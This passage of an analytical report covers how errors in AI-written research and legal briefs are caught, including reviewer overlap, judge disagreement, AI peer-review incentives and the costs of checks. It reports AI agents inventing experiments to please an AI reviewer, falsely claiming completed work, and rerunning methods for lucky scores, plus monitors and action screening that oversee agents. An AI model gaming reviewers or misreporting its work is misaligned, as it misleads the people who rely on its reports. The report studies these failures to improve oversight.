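The high recall in the last row came from 512 comments that GPT-5.5 made on the ten papers. Nobody knows how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. In FLAWS, only about one in 22 of the passages GPT 5 flagged pointed to the planted error. The rest may include real mistakes in the original papers, so this ratio doesn't measure precision, but a person would still have to read every passage.

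Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, and in all seven he had deleted something. From one paper he removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and all excluded participants. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and reported the best. A reader can look for such gaps with a checklist of what that type of study should report. But even a perfect reader can't tell from the paper alone what happened during the research, which is why the LLM judge in Luo and colleagues' audit did much better with logs and code.

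### Human experts

Peer reviewers miss errors too. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which experts overlooked major errors and recommended acceptance. The 60 papers that Bianchi and colleagues examined had all passed peer review but contained at least 263 mistakes. Reviewers may have noticed some of the small mistakes without mentioning them, but they are less likely to have done so with the 86 potentially substantive ones.

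These tests can't show whether people or models catch more errors. In an early experiment by Liu and Shah, language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, takes this as a sign that models can match human experts, but showing this would require human scores on the same papers. Bianchi, Xi and Litvak did not have human reviewers look for the planted errors either.

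There is better evidence that people and models look for different things. Liu and colleagues cite research in which AI reviews focused on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than human experts did. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may differ. The human reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study also rejected two papers with honestly reported numbers because of poor design and weak conclusions. An expert's time is probably best spent judging novelty, design and conclusions, and deciding which of an AI reviewer's objections are right.

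### The same model or a different one

An agent that checks its own work can repeat the oversight it is looking for, as in the "41/41" report. However, Kirgis and colleagues' lead agents did catch their subagents' errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared several ways of getting a second opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. Claude and three other models reviewed them. In the last four rows of the table, the reviewer saw only the finished piece.

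| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, in the conversation where it wrote the piece | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass in that conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new conversation | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% |

The precision figures are too low because Song counted every objection that did not match a planted error as wrong, even if the defect was real. Reviewing in a new conversation was not clearly better than reviewing in the original one. But a second review in the original conversation did significantly worse than a review in a new one on precision and recall combined, so asking "are you sure?" is a poor check.

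Two Claude reviews in new conversations together found 64 of the 150 errors. With GPT-5.4 doing one of the two reviews, the total rose to 85. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The scoring may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because 20 of its 30 reviews in the run used for this comparison were in English, and the software compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors.

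Other tests gave conflicting results on whether running the same model again finds more errors. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors. In FLAWS, GPT 5 found 31% of the GPT 5-written errors it had missed in its earlier search. More lenient scoring explains part of that gain, but some of it is probably real. Another run is worth trying when no other capable model is available.

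### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 20%, and the second checker has added nothing. For two checkers with the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.2, a correlation of 0.25 gives 8% and a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

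Song's results allow the same calculation with real reviewers. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Adding the second model helped, since only 65 errors were missed by both, but that number would have been about 54 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.3.

The difference grows with the number of reviewers. If the eleven systems in Litvak's main table missed errors independently, their recall implies that an error would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of being missed by all of them, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100 errors. Pooling every system's output actually raised the total from 71 to 93, and no system found the other seven. The pool also contained more than 3,600 comments on ten papers, including duplicates.

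Some errors are hard for any reviewer to catch, but models also share wrong beliefs. On HELM, a public leaderboard, two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers. Choosing the two best models therefore improves each review but may make their mistakes more alike. Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. One from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated link between them.

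A majority vote can hide the right answer when models share a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. The vote also counted weak models as much as strong ones, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader would do better to investigate where models disagree than to accept the majority answer.

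When two checkers review the same paper, following up objections from either one catches more errors but brings in false alarms from both. Following up only the objections they share reduces false alarms, but two independent checkers that each catch 80% of the errors would both catch only 64% of them. For the first check of an important paper, it usually makes sense to accept objections from either checker and have a person sort them.

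### Two judges and 30 submissions

The integrity verdicts in Into the Unknown came from one LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 also grade 30 of the 135 submissions, three or four from each of the nine agents, using the same instructions and questions.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 passes | Claude Opus 5.5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra passes | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra fails | 7 | 17 |

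The judges agreed on 22 submissions, but Claude passed 12 and Astra only 6. When Claude graded the same submission more than once, its answers to individual questions matched 98% to 100% of the time, and Astra's matched 93% to 99% of the time. But the two judges' answers to integrity questions matched each other only 81% of the time.

Having a judge review the same submission several times reveals random variation in its verdicts, but not bias. A judge that always accepts a certain kind of mismatch between paper and code will accept it on every reading. The four readings that Astra gave each submission in the original benchmark are therefore little evidence of whether it was too strict or too lenient.

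Claude's developer, Anthropic, also made some of the agents, so Claude might favour them. The table shows the average share of integrity questions that each judge marked as failed.

| Developer of the agent | Submissions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

In percentage points, Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. Proportionally, it was more lenient towards OpenAI's agents, which had few failures to begin with. Their failure rate fell by nearly two thirds, compared with about half for Anthropic's. The differences in leniency between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.26), but a real bias could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

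Even a significant difference would not show that the developer caused it. Claude ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and Astra in OpenAI's Codex, with different restrictions on the files they could open, so the software might be the cause. The test also compares only two models, one of which may simply be stricter. To isolate the developer's effect, researchers would need to run several models from each developer in the same software, on many more submissions, and have human experts settle the disputed answers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues left the 438 disputed answers unresolved, so their test does not show which judge was more accurate.

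Both judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, which makes that ranking somewhat more credible than either pass rate. Someone who had to rely on one of these papers could set aside the 17 that both judges failed, then ask an expert about the eight they disagreed on. The five that both passed would still need their most important numbers checked, because two judges can miss the same fault.

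### The case for and against AI peer review

Conferences and journals have practical reasons to use AI reviewers. ICLR 2026 alone had 76,139 reviews. AAAI, another large AI conference, added AI-written reviews to the human ones for 2026. Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society are bringing assessments from the commercial tool Refine.ink into journal submissions. Few human teams would search 2,500 papers for faulty formulas, and five in six of the AI objections that Bianchi and colleagues checked were correct.

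The main argument against AI review is that authors and agents learn to tailor papers to it. Miyai and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their writing agent invented experiments to satisfy an AI reviewer and got a better score. Liu and colleagues cite research in which rewording a paper without changing its content changed its AI review score. AI reviewers have also accepted wholly fabricated papers in tests.

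Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such habits could spread. Authors choose either exploratory research or work designed mainly to get accepted, and reviewers either assess papers carefully or judge them quickly from superficial signs of quality. In the main example, acceptance adds 1 to an author's payoff, while exploratory work subtracts 0.2 and acceptance-oriented work subtracts 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others, and superficial reviewers do the reverse.

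| Reviewers | Author's gain from exploratory work | Author's gain from acceptance-oriented work |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 |
| All superficial | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |

If y is the share of reviews that are superficial, the advantage to an author of acceptance-oriented work is −0.1 + 0.4y, which is positive once y exceeds one quarter. Acceptance-oriented work also increases reviewers' load, which makes shortcuts more attractive to them. If x is the share of authors who do such work, the advantage to a reviewer of being superficial is −0.2 + 0.4x, which is positive once x exceeds one half.

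The community can therefore settle into either of two stable states. Careful review and exploratory research support each other in the first, while superficial review and acceptance-oriented work support each other in the second, where no individual gains by changing alone. Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both states, so publication counts look the same. But if an acceptance-oriented paper, once accepted, has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 in the first state to 0.39 in the second.

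An institution can break the cycle by assigning careful reviews to a share of papers. If all voluntary reviews are superficial, it has to cover more than 75% of papers, because authors return to exploratory work once fewer than a quarter get a superficial review. It can instead give careful reviewers a reward of more than 0.2, the most they could gain from taking shortcuts. Weaker measures can protect a healthy community but may fail once bad habits are established.

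Liu and colleagues chose the numbers behind these thresholds for illustration and do not claim to forecast what will happen at any conference. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 times as much as exploratory ones, the supposedly bad state would be the better one. The model shows that the cycle is possible, and evidence that authors can exploit AI reviewers makes it plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly authors and reviewers affect each other in practice.

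In the model, AI review isn't necessarily superficial, since people take shortcuts too and software can help with careful checking. How tempted a reviewer is to take a shortcut depends on how much time it saves. In the example, if AI tools cut that saving by more than half, careful review would be the better choice for reviewers even when every author wrote for acceptance, and the bad state would no longer be stable. Whether AI review does harm therefore depends largely on whether institutions use it to check claims or to produce scores.

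AI reviewers are safer to use for checking claims than for scoring papers. An author can raise a score without improving the research, but a person can confirm or reject an objection to a particular formula. Models also seem better at checking claims. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models found more flaws when asked to look for errors than when asked for a general review. If an agent has already revised a paper to satisfy one AI reviewer, the final check should go to a reviewer whose comments the agent has not seen.

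## What the checks cost and how much checking to do

Checking takes computing, expert hours and time, and it sometimes leads people to reject true claims. The burden often falls on someone other than the person who made the error. Authors bear most of it if they check before submitting. After that, reviewers, editors, opposing lawyers and judges do the work, and an honest author can lose a publication because of a false alarm.

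An error that nobody catches in time can lead to legal fees, retractions, wasted follow-up work and lost trust, and the harm falls largely on other people. Affable Avenue lost its case because of its lawyer's fabricated citations, and a scientist who spends six months building on an invented result usually can't get compensation for that time.

Courts complain about the burden of checking for fake citations but seldom measure it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes a Texas judge who wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". In New York, Judge Lee Dunst found that five cases cited in a motion did not exist. He then had to research how courts punish such conduct instead of settling a routine question of procedure.

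People who don't bear all the consequences of their errors will tend to check too little. Fee awards partly correct this. The National Law Review reports that when Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull, she reasoned that MacMull's investigation had saved the court substantial time.

### What each check costs

Computing is the cheapest part of checking. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) timed language models as they judged whether references were genuine. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) estimates what it costs to have models find the relevant passages in a cited article and judge whether they support the claim. Judging whether an agent's research is any good costs much more.

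| Check | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up references by software | About 12 minutes for 100 long papers | *HalluCiteChecker* |
| Judging a reference with a language model | 1 to 10 seconds for most models | Kim and colleagues |
| Judging whether a source supports a claim, by software | 1.1 to 1.2 cents per citation | *Understanding before verifying* |
| Grading an agent's paper, code and logs with an LLM judge | About 28 minutes per submission | Lee and colleagues |
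| Grading an agent's paper in depth by an expert | Days | Kirgis and colleagues |

*CheckIfExist* (2026), which describes one of the free checkers, calls spotting false references by hand demanding and time-consuming. Figures for how many minutes a person needs to check a reference are hard to find, so the five minutes used below is an assumption.

At 1.2 cents per citation, checking the support for 60 claims costs about 73 cents, so price is no reason to skip it. Accuracy is a bigger problem. The best automatic set-up in *Understanding before verifying* reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 when choosing among three verdicts for 144 citations from library and information science. Even when people had rewritten the claims and picked out the relevant passages, the best model reached only 0.75.

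Cheap software can also lead to high labor costs, because a person has to look at every flag. Kim and colleagues tested 13 checkers on 1,119 references and found that they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of the genuine ones. A simple DOI lookup had the lowest rate, but it found only 22% of the faulty references. With database searches, GPT-5.1 found 96.7% of the faulty references, up from 83.7% without them, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the genuine ones, up from 41.1%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match.

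### When a check pays

A check is worth doing if

C < p × d × L

where C is the cost of the check, including time spent on false alarms, p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, and L is the loss avoided by finding it.

Take a legal brief with 60 citations. Assume that a person needs five minutes to confirm that a case exists, that this person's time costs $300 an hour, and that each citation has a 2% chance of being invented, independently of the others. Checking all 60 takes five hours and costs $1,500. The chance that at least one is invented is

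1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

If the check also finds every invented citation, and missing one always costs as much as the fee award in *Flycatcher* (about $39,000), the expected loss without the check is about $27,400, or 18 times the cost of checking.

A missed citation often doesn't lead to such a loss, because some invented cases go unnoticed and many penalties are smaller. Let q be the chance that a brief with an invented citation leads to the loss. The check pays for itself if q is greater than 1,500/(0.70 × L). The table applies this threshold to *Flycatcher* and to penalties that Bloomberg Government reports.

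| Loss | Where the figure comes from | The check pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Low end of the usual range, according to Dunst in April 2025 | Never pays |
| $5,000 | High end of that range | 43% |
| $15,500 | A fine in Oregon, December 2025 | 14% |
| $39,000 | The award in *Flycatcher* | 5.5% |
| $59,500 | An award against an Illinois law firm and one of its partners | 3.6% |

The conclusion also reverses if invented citations are rare enough. With a loss of $39,000 and a q of 10%, checking every citation by hand costs more than it saves once the chance that a citation is invented falls below about 0.8%. Zhao and colleagues estimated this chance at 0.39% for arXiv in August 2025, so a reader with the same costs would lose money by looking up every reference in a typical preprint by hand.

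Invented citations also tend to occur together, which makes the 70% too high. Suppose the 60 citations form 20 groups of three, and each group has a 2% chance of being entirely invented. The expected number of invented citations is the same, but the chance of at least one falls to 33%. With a loss of $39,000, the check is then worth its cost only if q is above about 12%.

Courts still require lawyers to read the authorities they cite, whatever it costs. The example also leaves out suspension, damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client losing the case. The rule is more useful where nobody has a legal duty to check, or for deciding how much to check beyond what the duty requires.

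### Letting software look first

It is usually cheaper to have software check all the citations and a person follow up only on the ones it flags. The next table applies error rates from HALLMARK to the same 60 citations. It assumes that q is 10%, so a document that still contains an invented citation costs $3,900 on average. It also assumes that the person makes no mistakes, and it leaves out the small cost of computing.

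| Method | Citations a person checks | Cost of that time | Chance that an invented citation remains | Time plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | $0 | 70% | $2,740 |
| DOI lookup | 3 | $70 | 61% | $2,460 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without tools | 10 | $250 | 11% | $670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with an optional lookup tool | 27 | $660 | 1% | $710 |
| Lookup tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain entries | 3 | $80 | 1% | $130 |
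| Person checks everything | 60 | $1,500 | 0% | $1,500 |

Running the lookup tool before the model costs least by a wide margin, but that result probably overstates how well the tool would perform elsewhere. Kim and colleagues developed the tool alongside the benchmark, and they treat its scores as an upper bound. The benchmark's references come mostly from machine learning, so a checker of court citations could do much better or worse. The table still shows why a buyer should ask about false alarms as well as recall. Sonnet with the optional tool missed far fewer errors than Opus without tools, but its extra false alarms cancelled the benefit.

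A further check is worth doing only if the remaining errors would be expected to cost more than the check. After the review by Claude Opus 4.7, looking up the other 50 citations by hand would cost about $1,250 and remove an 11% chance of an error. That is worthwhile only if a remaining invented citation would cost more than about $11,700 on average. Someone preparing a routine internal memo could stop after the Claude review, but someone whose whole case depends on the document should continue.

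### The order of checks

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a small pilot study on student dissertations, recommends starting with the existence check, which an ordinary chatbot can help with for free. A person then looks at the failures, and spot-checks whether real sources support the claims. The same principle extends to research results:

| Check | Typical cost | Errors that remain |
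|---|---|---|
| Look up every reference and compare all its details | Seconds of computing, plus minutes per flag | Real sources that do not support the claim |
| Compare the main claims with the cited passages | About a cent each by software, far more by a person | Errors in the sources and in the author's own results |
| Match reported numbers to result files | Little if the files are well labelled | Made-up data, faulty code and undisclosed selection of results |
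| Read the code and repeat the main experiment | Hours or days, plus computing | Poor design and conclusions that are too broad |
| Have an expert judge design, conclusions and novelty | Days | Whatever the expert overlooks, and unpublished earlier work |

Few readers have the resources to run every check on every claim. *Understanding before verifying* advises publishers to prioritize citations behind central conclusions, numerical findings and choices of method, as well as claims with serious practical consequences. The same priorities make sense for reported results. If a decision depends on one number, the log behind it is worth checking before the background references.

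Starting with the cheapest check is a good default, but it does not always cost the least overall. Suppose one serious fault is enough to reject a document. A reference check costs $70 and has a 10% chance of finding such a fault, while a log check costs $200 and has a 50% chance. Starting with the references costs $70 plus a 90% chance of spending another $200, or $250 on average. Starting with the logs costs $200 plus a 50% chance of spending another $70, or $235 on average. If the checks find different faults independently, the reader should start with the one that has the lowest cost relative to its chance of finding a serious fault, C/(p × d). For many papers by research agents, this favours checking the logs first, since half of the submissions to Into the Unknown contained false claims of completed work.

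### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Suppose a report takes six hours to write and two to check. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour and checking still takes two hours, the total falls from eight hours to two and a half. If the AI draft needs four hours of checking, the total is four and a half. The saving disappears only when checking takes seven and a half hours. Even if AI wrote the report instantly, the job would still take as long as the checking.

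The best evidence on how this works out over time comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had called in June 2025 for AI to double their output. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level by April 2026. Part of that increase occurred across the whole company and may have had other causes, so the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods put the average gain below 20%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact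 effect is uncertain.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by automating review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

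Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of changes with no human review rose roughly ninefold, so the company saved time partly by having people check less. Reviewers would have had to comment on nearly twice as many changes as they did to cover the same share as before.

The lost reviews may not have been worth much. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither AI-written changes nor AI adoption led to a clear increase in follow-up repairs. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss some defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. Their data would not show a fault that causes trouble in three years.

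Other software studies disagree about whether AI makes developers faster. He et al. cite controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, and a field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, an increase far too small to cancel a doubling of output. However, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. The average effort per reviewed change can therefore look reasonable even when many changes get no review.

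*Level Up!* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, found that those who used AI for review still reported difficulties from having too much to review. AI review may still help, since teams with too much to review may be the ones that adopt it. But it also adds some checking of its own, as 89% of the developers surveyed checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid.

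None of these studies measured legal or scientific work, so their results may not apply there. Software has automated tests and can often be repaired after release, while a brief can cause harm the day a lawyer files it. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that AI's efficiency was worth the inconvenience of dealing with hallucinations in his own work. He has seen more of these failures than almost anyone, but this is only his opinion about his own experience.

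Whether AI saves time also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. A lawyer always had to read the cited cases, so the extra work comes from looking for cases that do not exist and replacing them. Someone who previously wrote only from sources they had read may save much less time, because they now have to read unfamiliar sources that the AI chose.

### When AI does much of the research

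In June 2026, Anthropic said that human code review had become a bottleneck there too as Claude wrote more of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, this means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. In about 90% of the work, people collaborate with Claude, which can do large parts under close direction. Anthropic does not claim that Claude does any of the work fully autonomously.

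The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000 actions. This figure describes control over what agents do and doesn't measure whether their findings are correct, since an agent could run only permitted commands and still report the wrong number.

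METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which used a survey on the use of the company's model as evidence about automated research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and wording, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. These criticisms do not apply directly to the 26%, which is a different measure, but that figure also comes from Anthropic. The company has committed to embedding outside evaluators, who could test such claims against internal records.

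#### Results that a benchmark can test

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes unusually thorough checks. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs, out of small language models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and public benchmarks measured their progress.

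Before each experiment, the agent described its method, and the software locked the description so that the agent could not change it after seeing the results. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another compared the code with the description. A separate program then scored the trained model. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about one further benchmark, which the researchers used to check whether improvements carried over to new material. For all ten behaviours, the model trained with the agents' top method scored higher than the untrained model on this hidden benchmark.

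These measures guard against mismatches between paper and code and against selection by test score, but they have gaps. The monitors used the same model as the agents, so they may miss the same problems. The test for damage to general abilities could miss a drop of about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet every method passed the test.

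After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' records for cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had run the same method again, hoping for a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected.

The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the seven behaviours they made proposals for. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

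An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the computing for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. An hour of human checking therefore costs about as much as 37 hours of agent work. Having a researcher spend an hour inspecting each of the 1,601 methods would cost about $240,000. Automated tests make this kind of research affordable because people need to examine only the few methods that pass.

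#### Questions that no test settles

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. A benchmark can show that a method is bad, however persuasively it is described. Experts have to judge whether a researcher asked a useful question, chose suitable evidence or should have abandoned an approach, because no benchmark can test these things, and experts disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

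Careful grading by people who know the question well is more informative, but it took days per paper, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 model budget. At $150 an hour, two eight-hour days of expert review would cost $2,400, more than the agent's model use.

Someone must also act on what a check finds to avoid a loss, so L in the decision rule counts only the loss avoided this way. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. A review that only lengthens the limitations section may avoid very little loss.

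Experts can reduce the work of checking by writing down in advance what a successful answer must show. Lee and colleagues did this with the scientists who proposed their research problems. The scientists had to make 112 edits to the task descriptions and grading criteria, but an LLM judge then needed only about 63 hours to grade submissions that had taken the agents 1,943 hours to produce. A laboratory that cannot state its criteria in advance should set aside expert time for checking before it starts the agents, because agents can produce papers much faster than anyone can assess them.
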